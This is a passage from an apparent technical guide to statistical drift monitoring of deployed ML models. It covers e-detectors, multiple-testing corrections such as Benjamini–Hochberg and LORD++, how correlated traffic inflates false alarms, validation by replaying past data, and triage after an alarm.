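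Even with the exact odds, a lasting shift gradually comes to count as normal, because the odds adapt to the incoming data. If a shift is present from the start, the average payoff halves once the monitor has processed as many new inputs as the reference sample contains. Kuang and Xia's bound on the delay grows with the square root of the length of the quiet period, whereas Liu and colleagues' bound grows only with its logarithm. Neither study compares the two methods directly.

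This guarantee, like the permutation test's, holds on average over possible reference samples. Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor with a stronger guarantee, valid for every reference sample and every distribution, would be no more likely to detect a shift than to raise a false alarm.

Even with the weaker guarantee, a finite reference sample limits what a method can detect if the method makes no assumption about the distribution. An endless stream of shifted inputs is enough to learn the new distribution exactly, but the old one must still be estimated from the reference sample. For a normal distribution whose mean shifted by μ standard deviations before monitoring began, the chance of ever detecting the shift at α = 5% is at most Φ(√n × μ − 1.645), where n is the number of reference requests. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, this limit is 47% with 1,000 reference requests, 94% with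 4,000 and practically 100% with 20,000. If the shift happens after monitoring begins, the inputs that arrive before it also help, because they are further examples of the old distribution.

### Betting compared with fixed batches

Betting has less power than a single test when operators know in advance when they will make their only decision. Suppose a pilot in the example ends after 2,500 requests, and operators want to know whether the scores have been 0.05 too high since the start. One test at the end, with a 5% false-alarm probability, has 80% power. A bet that matches the shift exactly has a 66% chance of reaching 20 by then. It would need about 3,400 requests for 80% power, and more if the bettor had to learn the size of the shift. But if operators can let the bet run until it raises an alarm, it takes about 2,400 requests on average, and often far fewer.

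Two recent methods recover some of the lost power when the horizon is known. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, run the same bet on many streams without a shift, record the highest wealth in each and use roughly the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. In the example, this would lower the threshold from 20 to about 8, and the alarm in the table would come in hour 4. The new threshold is valid only up to the chosen horizon. Calibrating it at α = 5% takes at least 19 separate full-length runs, or more than five years of normal traffic for a 100-day horizon. Simulation can replace real traffic when the no-shift distribution is known, as it is for the p-values of a standard conformal martingale.

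Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, build on the test that operators would have run at the end. At each check, the operators calculate the probability that this test will reject the no-shift hypothesis, assuming that the remaining data contain no shift. If the probability is high enough, they stop early and raise an alarm. Without a shift, this probability is a martingale that starts at the final test's significance level, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If the final test's level is 4.75% and the operators raise an alarm whenever the predicted probability reaches 95%, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. Holmes and Walker report near-optimal power, but the method needs a planned final sample size, which an endless stream doesn't have.

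On an endless stream, the main advantage of betting is that its guarantee holds even when checks are irregular and batch sizes change. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the data, and correlated traffic can break it. Many of the shifts that conformal martingales detect will also be harmless. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) reweight the comparison data so that the monitor can adapt to some input changes instead of raising an alarm.

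Batches keep the computation manageable. An e-detector with one fixed betting function stores only a single number, but the more adaptive methods need much more computation or memory. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's learning version updates about t²/2 products at step t. After 100 days in the example, that would mean 2.9 million updates for each new observation if the operators treated each hour as one observation, and 2.9 trillion if they treated each request as one. Liu and colleagues' fast algorithm needs memory proportional to the square of the number of observations, which is also impractical for single requests on a busy stream.

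With a batch, the operators can also report a period, a sample size and an estimated difference. They can't tell from a wealth of 42.5 how large the shift is or when it began. With restarted bets, they can estimate when it began from the start of the most successful bet, just as they can from the CUSUM's last zero.

The operators can combine the two approaches by betting on the p-values of their existing batch tests. They can use any test, including KS or MMD, as long as the reference sample is large enough that its sampling error is negligible. With the function 0.5/√p and one-sided tests of the six hourly means, wealth reaches 24 in hour 5. The alarm is raised in the same hour as with the tailored e-value, but the operators don't have to guess the size of the shift.

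## Monitoring many features or models at once

The operators in the example have so far watched one number per request, but most monitors track many features of each input, such as its length, its language or the age of the customer's account. Suppose the operators record 50 features, rescale each one as they did the score, and test every feature each hour. That makes 1,200 tests a day, or 120,000 in 100 days. A level of 1/2,400 per test gave one false alarm per 100 days with a single score, but it gives 50 false alarms with 50 features. Singh notes that drift-detection pipelines rarely correct for this increase.

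### The cost of 50 features

To keep the whole system's false alarm rate at one per 100 days, the operators need a significance level of 1/120,000 per test. The table shows how this level affects a two-sided hourly test on one shifted feature.

| | One feature monitored | 50 features monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Level per test | 1/2,400 | 1/120,000 |
| Threshold in standard errors | 3.53 | 4.46 |
| Power against a shift of 0.05 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
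| Power against a shift of 0.1 | 36% | 10% |
| Power against a shift of 0.2 | 99.7% | 97% |

Large shifts remain easy to detect, but the average time to detect a shift of 0.05 grows from about 39 hours to three weeks. The correction adds much less delay if the operators accumulate evidence over time. With a pair of CUSUMs on each feature, tuned to a shift of 0.05, the delay grows only from 6.2 to 9.3 hours, because a CUSUM's delay depends on the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm.

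The operators can divide the allowance unequally. If they give half of it to the model's confidence score and split the rest among the other 49 features, the power to detect a shift of 0.1 is 29% for the score and 8% for each of the others.

The same arithmetic applies to segments of the traffic and to models. A team that monitors 20 models, each with its own target of one false alarm per 100 days, will investigate a false alarm every five days on average. It makes more sense to set one target for the whole team and divide it among everything they monitor.

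### Joint tests, Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The calculation above is a Bonferroni correction across features, which divides the hour's total level of 1/2,400 by 50. The operators can instead run one joint test on all the features, such as MMD. A simpler joint test is to divide each feature's hourly mean by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If the features are independent and nothing has shifted, this sum averages 50, and it exceeds 90.4 in one hour out of 2,400.

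The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tests features separately but lets them help one another. For K features and a target q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the rth smallest p-value is at most r × q/K.
3. Flag the r features with the smallest p-values.

With 50 features and q = 5%, the first four cut-offs are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0013, 0.0021 and 0.0035 and all the others are above 0.05, the procedure flags those four features, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

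The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that have not shifted. The share counts as zero when nothing is flagged. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe this as a way of managing resources, since it allows some false alarms as long as the list of flagged features remains useful overall.

If no feature has shifted, though, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging anything. At q = 5%, the procedure would raise false alarms as often as a single hourly test at the 5% level. To meet the target in the example, the operators need q = 1/2,400.

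The next table gives the chance of an alarm in one hour after each of three changes. The features are independent, and each method has a total level of 1/2,400.

| Change | Joint sum of squares | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts by 0.2 | 47% | 97% | 97% |
| Ten features shift by 0.1 | 99.9% | 64% | 66% |
| All 50 features shift by 0.05 | almost 100% | 10% | 10% |

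Separate tests are better than a joint test at detecting a large shift in one feature, but worse at detecting small shifts in many. The joint test also doesn't identify which features shifted. Benjamini–Hochberg raises an alarm hardly more often than Bonferroni, and its main benefit is a longer list of shifted features. *Distribution Shift*, a guide to the DataEval monitoring library, accordingly recommends Bonferroni when a shift in any single feature calls for action, and false-discovery control when users want to know which features shifted.

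*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulated 20 features, five of which had shifted. Bonferroni correction detected 61% of the shifted features. Benjamini–Hochberg detected 91%, and on average 4.8% of its flags were false. Without any correction, 26% of the flags were false. The methods rank as theory predicts, but the 26% figure is doubtful because testing 15 unshifted features at the 5% level should make only about 11% of the flags false.

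Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six joint detectors on 100 data streams. They kept the overall strength of the change constant but spread it over 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams. Detectors designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one stream changed. As the change spread, they lost that advantage, and a detector based on the James–Stein estimator, which pools information across streams, became more competitive.

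Operators who don't know what kind of change to expect can run a joint test and a Bonferroni test side by side, each with half the false-alarm allowance. In the example, this gives at least a 95% chance of an alarm in each of the table's three rows.

### Correlated features

Real features overlap. A request's length in words and its length in characters, for instance, nearly always move together. In the extreme case, all 50 features are copies of one:

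- Bonferroni still keeps false alarms below the target, but it is wasteful. The operators would get a false alarm about every 14 years and pay for it in power.
- The joint sum of squares would raise a false alarm in 18% of hours, because its threshold assumes independence. A permutation test that shuffles whole requests avoids this by keeping each request's features together.
- Benjamini–Hochberg would flag all 50 features whenever their common p-value was at most q, so it would lose no power.

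Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. To make it hold for any kind of dependence, the operators have to divide the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5.

Correlation between features was a serious problem at Meta, where a dataset can have tens of thousands of them. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues report in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) that engineers there first set alerts for any feature whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30%. The alerts were so often false that the engineers silenced them. The replacement, GATE, uses about a month of history to group correlated features. Each day it computes six statistics per feature, such as the mean and the share of non-missing values, and compares them with those from recent days. It then averages the results within each group and raises an alarm if the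 averages are unusual.

On Instagram data, GATE's alarms were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. Shankar and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if the model's performance then dropped, so the result doesn't show how often GATE would raise an alarm when there is no shift. Averaging over a large group of features can also hide a fault in one of them.

### Earning back the error budget

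Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but a monitor's p-values arrive one after another. Online procedures set each test's significance level using only the results so far. They start with a small error allowance, use some of it on every test and add to it after each alarm.

One such rule, called LORD++, comes from Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*. It uses a decreasing sequence γ₁, γ₂, … that adds up to 1. If τ₁, τ₂, … are the tests that raised alarms and W is the starting budget, the level for test t is

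Wγₜ + (q − W)γₜ₋τ₁ + q × (γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …),

counting only alarms before test t. Suppose the operators apply the rule to hourly tests of one feature with q = 5%, W = 2.5% and the paper's default sequence:

1. In hour 1, the level is 0.025 × 0.050 = 0.00125.
2. With no alarms, the level falls to about 0.00001 by hour 100.
3. If hour 100 raises an alarm, the rule adds 0.025 × γ₁, and the level for hour 101 jumps to 0.00126.
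4. By hour 110 it has fallen to 0.0001. A second alarm would earn twice as much as the first.

The rule works because the expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the significance levels used. LORD++ keeps that sum below q times the number of alarms, so each alarm raises the limit and allows further testing. The guarantee on the false discovery rate requires independent p-values.

A long period without alarms uses up the budget. After 2,400 hours without an alarm, the level in the example is about one in 2.8 million, and power against a shift of 0.1 is under 3%. Researchers call this alpha-death. Ramdas and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, "piggybacking", in which a run of correct alarms builds up a large budget that allows a string of false ones.

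Their remedy is the decaying-memory false discovery rate, which multiplies the weight of every past alarm by a constant δ, slightly below 1, at each step. With hourly tests and δ = 0.99, an alarm counts half as much after 69 hours. If the budget runs out, the operators stop testing until the weight of the old alarms has decayed, then restart.

In *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) object that a paused monitor would miss even an extreme anomaly. They instead set a minimum level of q × η × (1 − δ), where η is a constant they add to the number of remembered alarms when they compute the false share. With q = 10%, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, this minimum is 0.001.

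This prevents alpha-death, but a quiet hourly stream will then produce a false alarm at least once every 1,000 hours on average. To allow an average wait of 2,400 hours between false alarms, δ would have to be about 0.996. After a long quiet period, the method is therefore much like an ordinary test with a constant level.

### Experiments with decaying memory

Rebjock and colleagues simulated streams of 20,000 points, of which between 0.01% and 90% were anomalous, with q = 10% and δ = 0.99. As anomalies became rarer, the power of the standard rules fell towards zero, while the decaying-memory rules still found a substantial share of the anomalies. The decaying-memory rate stayed under control, but the ordinary share of false alarms rose.

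They also tried the rules on the Server Machine Dataset, in which 4.16% of time points are anomalous. Neither kind of rule met its target for the ordinary false discovery rate very precisely. The decaying-memory rules had more power at strict targets and found more anomalies at the same actual share of false alarms.

At each time point, the researchers used the smallest p-value from several measurements without correcting for the number of measurements, which probably contributed to the missed targets. With 20 independent measurements, the smallest p-value falls below 0.01 at 18% of normal time points.

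In simulated data, the decaying-memory rules offered about the same trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms as a fixed threshold. Their advantage is that users can choose a target in advance, without labelled examples. The paper gives no method for choosing δ.

### Whether the false discovery rate suits rare, lasting shifts

These procedures were designed for streams with many separate discoveries, but an input stream may have only one real shift a year. If the operators in the example detect that shift and get one false alarm per 100 days, about 78% of their alarms are false. To reduce that share to 10%, they would need at most one false alarm every nine years. The share depends heavily on how often the inputs shift, which the operators don't control and usually don't know.

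Shifts also persist, whereas an anomaly may affect a single data point. A large shift that nobody repairs for a week can raise 168 hourly alarms. A procedure with q = 10% counts these as 168 discoveries and so allows about 17 false alarms later or on other features, although the operators would regard the whole week's alarms as one discovery. If they use an online procedure, they should count each episode once and stop testing the affected feature until they have investigated.

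The false discovery rate also depends on when operators check the monitor. When the inputs haven't shifted, every alarm is false, but the decaying-memory false discovery rate at any fixed hour can still be low because most hours have no recent alarm and count as zero. Operators check the monitor when it raises an alarm, so this low rate understates how often the alarms they see are false.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) generalize this observation in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. They show that any monitor with a finite mean time to false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. The worst case is taken over all possible times of change and all stopping times, which are rules for deciding when to stop and report using only the data so far. Suppose nothing ever shifts and the operators stop at the first alarm. Raising the threshold delays that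 alarm, but it will still come eventually, and every shift reported will be false.

Their simulation tested an earlier CUSUM method by Gandy and Lau, which aims to keep the false discovery rate at 5% at each fixed time. With 100 unshifted streams, the rate was 5.1%, 5.4% and 4.7% at times 100, 200 and 400. But when the researchers stopped at the first alarm within 400 steps, the rate was 90.6%.

### Error over patience

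Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error by the expected monitoring time. Their measure, error over patience, is the largest value of

(false discovery rate when the operators stop)/(expected time until they stop)

over all times of change and all stopping times with a finite average. If it is at most a, the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/a. With a = 1/2,400 per hour, the operators in the example meet their usual target. They also know that any stopping rule that takes 240 hours or less on average has a false discovery rate of at most 10%, even if some features have already shifted.

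To achieve this, the operators run one e-detector per feature, which accumulates evidence by repeatedly restarting bets. They then apply one of two rules to the K current values:

- e-d-Bonferroni flags every feature whose value is at least K/a.
- e-d-BH finds the largest r for which the rth highest value is at least K/(a × r), and flags the r highest.

For 50 features and a = 1/2,400, the e-d-BH thresholds are 120,000, 60,000, 40,000, 30,000 and so on. If the four highest values are 70,000, 50,000, 45,000 and 20,000, the third passes its threshold, so e-d-BH flags the top three. e-d-Bonferroni flags none, because it controls the expected number of false flags, which is stricter than controlling the share of flags that are false.

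The theorem behind both rules requires each feature's e-detector M to satisfy

E[M at time min(τ, ξ − 1)] ≤ E[min(τ, ξ − 1)],

where τ is the stopping time and ξ is the time at which that feature shifts. Until a feature shifts, in other words, its expected evidence can't exceed the expected monitoring time. This must hold for every stopping time with a finite average, including those that use data from other features, and whether or not other features have shifted.

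The features can be correlated. It is enough that, until a feature shifts, each of its new e-values has an expected value of at most 1 given the history of all the features. This condition can fail if one feature predicts another, as in the paper's extreme example, where one stream reveals the next value of another. Sampling error in a shared reference sample can also violate this condition.

The simulations used 100 independent streams, a shift of half a standard deviation and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate at any stopping time up to 400 steps. The table shows how often each method raised a false alarm when nothing shifted and how long it took to flag 80% of the shifted streams.

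| Method | False alarm within 400 steps | Delay, 10 streams shifted | Delay, 50 streams shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate detectors, no correction for 100 streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |

e-d-BH gains most when many streams shift together. For a single shifted feature it has the same threshold as e-d-Bonferroni. In a separate comparison, detectors that only had to report that something had changed usually raised an alarm sooner, because they could pool evidence from all the streams.

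Operators can also keep the ordinary false discovery rate at or below q at every stopping time by replacing the e-detectors with bets that share a single starting stake. The mean time to false alarm is then infinite. In the example, detecting a shift of 0.05 after 100 quiet days would take roughly 12 hours longer with the paper's suggested stakes.

The guarantees for both versions cover only the features flagged at the moment the operators stop, and they assume each feature shifts at most once. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open how to count errors when operators repair a fault, reset the monitor and carry on, as they would with a deployed model.

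## Checking the false-alarm rate on real traffic

The false-alarm rates calculated so far assume that inputs are independent, or at least exchangeable, when there is no shift. Live traffic rarely meets either condition. People send several related requests in a row, programs submit the same kind of job all night, and a news story can change what people ask about for a day. Operators may regard all of this as normal, but it makes batches vary more than the formulas predict, so operators need to measure the false-alarm rate on their own traffic.

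### Requests that come in groups

Suppose the 1,000 requests in an hourly batch come from 100 users who send ten each, and scores from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. Differences between users then account for 30% of the variance in the scores. For groups of m requests with correlation ρ, the variance of the batch mean is larger than it would be for independent requests by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

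Each request has nine partners here, so the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard deviation of the hourly mean is √3.7 = 1.92 times as large, or 0.061 instead of 0.032, and the batch is only as informative as 270 independent requests. A one-sided test at a nominal 1% has its threshold at 2.33 standard errors if the requests are assumed independent, but that is only 1.21 of the actual standard errors, so the test raises a false alarm 11% of the time.

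The error is worse at stricter levels:

| Nominal level | Actual false-alarm probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 11% | 11 |
| 1/2,400 | 4.1% | 99 |

Operators who wanted one false alarm per 100 days would get about one a day.

A single large customer can raise the false-alarm rate more than many small groups can. If one customer sends 300 of the 1,000 requests and the rest are independent, m becomes the average size of the group that a randomly chosen request belongs to, which is 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 1 = 90.7. With the same correlation, the variance is 28 times as large, and the nominal 1% test raises a false alarm in 33% of hours. This assumes that the customer's requests vary together from hour to hour.

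### Variation from day to day

The average score may also move slightly from one day to the next. Suppose these movements have a standard deviation of 0.01. All requests on the same day share the movement, so adding more of them doesn't average it out, and the variance of a batch mean is 0.01² + 1/n. A nominal 1% one-sided test then behaves as follows:

| Requests in the batch | Actual false-alarm probability |
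|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 24,000 | 10% |
| 240,000 | 32% |

A false-alarm rate that rises with batch size is a sign of shared variation, because groups of a fixed size would raise the rate by the same amount at every batch size.

If hourly tests at the 1% level are independent, only one false alarm in 100 is followed by another in the next hour. If a third are followed by another, neighbouring batches have something in common. A real shift also produces a run of alarms, so operators should check whether the scores return to normal without a repair. Alarms that recur at the same hour or on the same weekday suggest a cycle that the reference sample doesn't match.

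### Replaying a normal period

The operators can look for these problems by running the monitor on old data:

1. Choose a past period that they believe was normal and that they didn't use for the reference sample or the thresholds. They should exclude known incidents before looking at the alarms, because removing days on which the monitor raised an alarm would guarantee a good result.
2. Run the deployed code on this period in time order, with the same batches and data cleaning as in live use.
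3. Count the alarms and compare the total with the target.
4. Test whether the p-values are uniform.
5. Test whether successive p-values are correlated.
6. Add shifts of known size and measure the detection delay.

For step 4, the operators can use a KS test to compare the p-values with a uniform distribution. With the groups of ten described above, the largest gap between the two distributions is about 0.15. A week gives 168 hourly p-values, for which a gap above 0.105 is significant at the 5% level, so one week of data would usually be enough to detect the problem.

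For step 5, a common choice is the Ljung–Box test. If rₖ is the correlation between p-values k batches apart, the statistic for n p-values is

Q = n(n + 2) × sum over k = 1 to h of rₖ²/(n − k).

Without serial correlation, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. For hourly batches, h = 24 covers a day, and operators can check the weekly correlation separately at k = 168. In the day-to-day variation example, two hours on the same day have a correlation of about 0.09. This is easy to detect in 100 days of data, even though the hourly false-alarm rate has risen only from 1% to 1.3%. Detecting it matters because a daily test or a CUSUM on the same scores will do much worse.

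Neither test replaces counting alarms. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) monitored the errors of forecasting models. In one of their simulations, the Ljung–Box test found serial correlation in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised a false alarm in only two. The test can also miss a problem. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) applied it to the errors of a weather forecast, where one extreme value pushed all the estimated correlations towards zero. The p-value was close to 1, but the monitor raised between 115 and 277 alarms per run.

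### How little a short history shows

If the operators replay 100 days of traffic, a monitor that exactly meets their target of one false alarm per 100 days has a 37% chance of raising no alarm. A monitor with three times the intended rate still has a 5% chance of raising none. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true rate, assuming that alarms are independent.

| Period replayed | False alarms | Plausible rate per 100 days |
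|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 100 days | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 1 year | 4 | 0.3 to 2.8 |
| 1,000 days | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 |

If alarms come in runs, the operators should count each run once, which leaves them with even fewer events.

Counting p-values at a looser level than 1/2,400 gives more information from the same history. Of 2,400 independent hourly p-values, about 24 should be at or below 0.01, and counts from 15 to 33 would be normal. With the groups of ten, the count would be about 270. A correct count at 1% doesn't prove that the 1/2,400 level is correct, because the most extreme batches may have different causes.

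Published tests have the same difficulty. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes a monitor for models that flag harmful prompts. The monitor uses the KS distance to compare a sliding window of a classifier's scores with a reference sample. The author ran it on 50 streams without a shift, each at most 500 prompts long, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 distances. In later runs without a shift, 2.0% to 9.5% of streams had a false alarm, depending on which of four classifiers was monitored.

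That range may be mostly due to chance. The 97th percentile of 50 values depends on the two or three highest, and a threshold chosen this way can easily have an actual false-alarm probability from about 1% to 12%. The later runs weren't an independent check either, because they all used the same 500 prompts, which were also one of the 50 calibration streams.

The author also tried a betting method that needs no separate threshold for each classifier. Depending on the classifier, it raised a false alarm in 0.0% to 1.0% of 200 streams, which the author calls an empirical result, not a proven limit. These streams were drawn at random from the 500 scores in the reference sample, so they show little about new traffic. A different betting test raised no alarm in 40 streams, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.8%.

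The choice of traffic mattered more than any of this. For one classifier, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate was 4.3% on prompts like those used for calibration. The rate rose to 23.4% when the author mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, including general chat, code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The effect on a CUSUM is unclear, because its false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run and stayed near 6% in another, and the author couldn't explain the difference. Operators should therefore replay their own traffic, from all its usual sources, instead of relying on a benchmark dataset.

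### Adding shifts of known size

A monitor that never raises an alarm would pass every check so far. To measure detection delay, the operators can copy the data from the normal period and alter it from a random moment onward, for instance by adding 0.05 to every score or replacing 5% of the requests with requests of another kind. They repeat this with many starting moments and several sizes of shift.

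An alarm before the shift begins should not count as a detection. The safety-classifier study ran 800 streams in which 500 harmless prompts came before 300 mostly harmful ones. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800, but in 68 the first alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no shift. Excluding streams with either problem left 694 valid detections, or 87%. With a window of 100 prompts, the average detection delay was 40 prompts. This average ranged from 24 to 94 depending on the classifier and the kind of shift, so a delay measured on one model may not apply to another.

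Those shifts were large, because nearly all the prompts changed at once. In a simulation with weaker shifts, the KS monitor detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of the prompts changed. A CUSUM could detect a change in 4% of the prompts, but took about 930 prompts to do so.

The operators should also read some of the inputs they add. One of the study's shifts consisted of harmful passages hidden inside long, harmless texts. The software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage entirely in 200 of the 300 examples, so the reported delays for that shift mostly measure how quickly the monitor detected the harmless text.

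Testing whether a monitor detects a shift requires also running it on an unchanged copy of the same period. When Han and colleagues added a lasting shift to their data, one monitor raised its next alarm within 96 steps in 54% of runs. But 53% of the gaps between its ordinary alarms were also that short, so the quick alarms were not evidence that it had detected the shift.

### Models that keep adjusting themselves

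Models that continue to learn while in use create another source of dependence. Han and Qu studied three pre-trained forecasting models on five public data series, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. Each model had an added component that used recent errors to correct its forecasts. They monitored the size of the errors with a conformal test martingale, which was set to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. It raised an alarm in all 135 runs, whereas the 5% limit would allow about seven.

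The 135 runs are weaker evidence than 135 independent runs would be, because they reuse five series with different models, settings and random seeds. The series may also contain real changes, since the researchers had only made sure not to corrupt them. The control experiments are more convincing. On exchangeable artificial scores, the same monitoring code raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. When Han and Qu ran the whole system, including the self-adjusting component, on artificial data without drift, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's scores therefore violated the martingale's assumption, but Han and Qu didn't identify which part of the system was responsible.

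Han and colleagues, who include both of those researchers, replaced the martingale with e-detectors. The e-detectors raised alarms in all 405 runs, including the earlier 135. The team then looked for causes and found three.

The first explains the alarms on artificial data. The system measured each error relative to its own estimate of normal noise, and it was still refining that estimate when monitoring began. The scores rose slowly from about 90 to 96, so each new score tended to rank high among the previous 250. All 60 runs raised an alarm when the system kept updating the estimate, but only one to three did when the researchers held it fixed. Extending the warm-up period from 500 steps to 2,000 removed all the alarms.

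Holding the estimate fixed made no difference on the real series, where all 45 runs still raised alarms. One reason is that the forecasts overlapped. Each covered the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. Even if the noise at each step is independent, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96. In a simulation with a perfectly specified model, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from two or three out of 60 to 58 or 59. A chat model can have a similar problem if each request contains the whole conversation so far, because successive requests then share most of their text.

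The third cause was present before any adjustment. Even without the added component, the forecasting models' errors triggered alarms in all 45 runs. When the researchers scaled the errors by their recent size, they triggered alarms in 39.

Self-adjustment can also hide a real shift. Han and colleagues added a lasting change and ran an e-detector on every 96th error of the original model. The detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. It raised no alarms on the errors of the self-adjusting version, which had quickly adapted to the change. Operators of such a model should monitor its inputs or the outputs of a frozen copy.

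### Repairing the thresholds

If requests come in groups, the operators can average each user's scores and calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages. For permutation tests, the fix is again to shuffle whole users. In the example with groups of ten, the hourly threshold for a rise goes up from 0.106 to 0.203, and power against a shift of 0.1 falls from 43% to about 5%. The 43% was wrong because it assumed that the batch contained 1,000 independent requests. Longer batches or a CUSUM can recover some of the lost power. The safety-classifier study recommends sampling requests from separate sessions, but warns that this alone doesn't make traffic exchangeable.

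If requests from the same day are related, the operators can resample whole days, provided they have many of them. Han and colleagues tested this kind of resampling on artificial data with independent scores. They set a CUSUM's threshold by resampling blocks from a 6,000-score reference period. With blocks of 500 scores, only 12 of which fit in the period, 62% of runs raised a false alarm, compared with 34% for blocks of 96 and 4% for single scores. Blocks have to be long enough to capture the dependence between requests, but a threshold based on only a dozen blocks is unreliable.

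A simpler fix is to take the threshold from past batches instead of shuffled inputs. The operators calculate the test statistic for N normal batches and use the kth highest value as the threshold. If a new batch is exchangeable with the old ones, its statistic exceeds this threshold with probability at most k/(N + 1). This bound holds for any kind of dependence within a batch. For daily batches at α = 0.01, the operators need 99 normal days and use the highest value as the threshold.

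However, the highest of 99 values varies a lot from one history to another, so the resulting mean time to false alarm has a 95% range from 27 days to more than ten years. If the daily means follow a normal distribution around a known average, the operators can narrow this range to about 44 to 250 days by estimating the standard deviation of those means from 100 days and setting the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average.

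Past batches also show how much the daily mean varies beyond sampling error. Suppose the daily means in the example have a standard deviation of 0.0119. Sampling 24,000 independent requests would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.0065, which leaves √(0.0119² − 0.0065²), or about 0.01, for day-to-day variation. Including this variation increases the daily threshold for flagging a rise from 0.015 to 0.028 and cuts the power to detect a shift of 0.02 from 78% to 26%. More traffic would hardly help, because it reduces only the sampling error. Combining evidence from several days increases power, as long as the day-to-day variation is independent from one day to the next.

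None of these thresholds removes correlation between batches. To remove it, operators can monitor prediction errors, as with a CUSUM on correlated data, using a prediction model that includes the hour and the type of day. They should fit this model on past data and then freeze it, since a model that keeps learning may adapt to a slow shift and hide it. They can also leave gaps between the data they test. When Han and colleagues gave the martingale only every 96th score, the number of real-data runs with an alarm fell from 45 out of 45 to 10 or 11. Most of that improvement came from testing less often, since alarms per score fell by only 17% to 42%.

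Allowing for correlation may still not be enough. Han and colleagues also adjusted a CUSUM's threshold for the serial dependence in each run's first 6,000 scores. The CUSUM then raised alarms in every run on four of the series and in none on the fifth, or 144 of 180 runs in total. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes that the reference period didn't contain. Operators who repair a monitor should therefore replay it again on a normal period that they didn't use to choose the repair.

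## Deciding what to do after an alarm

Many detection methods include no procedure for responding to an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out this gap in three recent methods for finding harmful shifts. A sensible approach is to start with the checks that take the least effort. The operators rule out a broken data pipeline, estimate when the shift began, and find which features or users changed before they gather evidence on whether the model's answers have got worse. An alarm justifies more of this work when it is more likely to be true.

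### The probability that an alarm is true

Suppose the operators test one batch a day at a level of 0.01, a shift begins about once a year, and the test has 90% power against it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm marks the start of a real shift is

(1/365 × 0.9)/(1/365 × 0.9 + 364/365 × 0.01) = 0.20.

About four alarms in five are therefore false. This share depends heavily on how often the inputs shift. With one shift a month, the probability that an alarm is real is 76%, and with one every five years it is 5%. Operators can use past incidents to estimate roughly how often shifts occur.

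An alarm is also more likely to be real when the difference is larger. A test that looks only for a rise has 90% power to detect a shift of 0.023, or 3.6 standard errors of a daily mean. If real shifts are that size, an alarm from a rise just over the threshold of 2.33 standard errors has a 2% chance of being real, while one from a rise of 4 standard errors has an 88% chance.

The operators can also wait to see whether a second batch confirms the alarm. The table shows the effect of three versions of this check on an alarm that starts with a 20% chance of being true.

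| Confirming batch | Real shifts confirmed | Chance of a real shift if confirmed | Chance of a real shift if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, level 0.05 | 82% | 80% | 4.5% |
| 24 hours, level 0.05 | 98% | 83% | 0.6% |
| 24 hours, level 0.01 | 90% | 96% | 2.4% |

If the operators act only after two alarms in a row at the 0.01 level, the average time to detect a shift that starts with a new batch rises from 1.1 days to 2.3. False alarms fall to about one every 28 years, far fewer than the operators' target of one per 100 days. They could loosen both tests to a level of 0.105 and still meet that target, but detection would take 2.0 days, so a single test at 0.01 is faster for a shift of this size.

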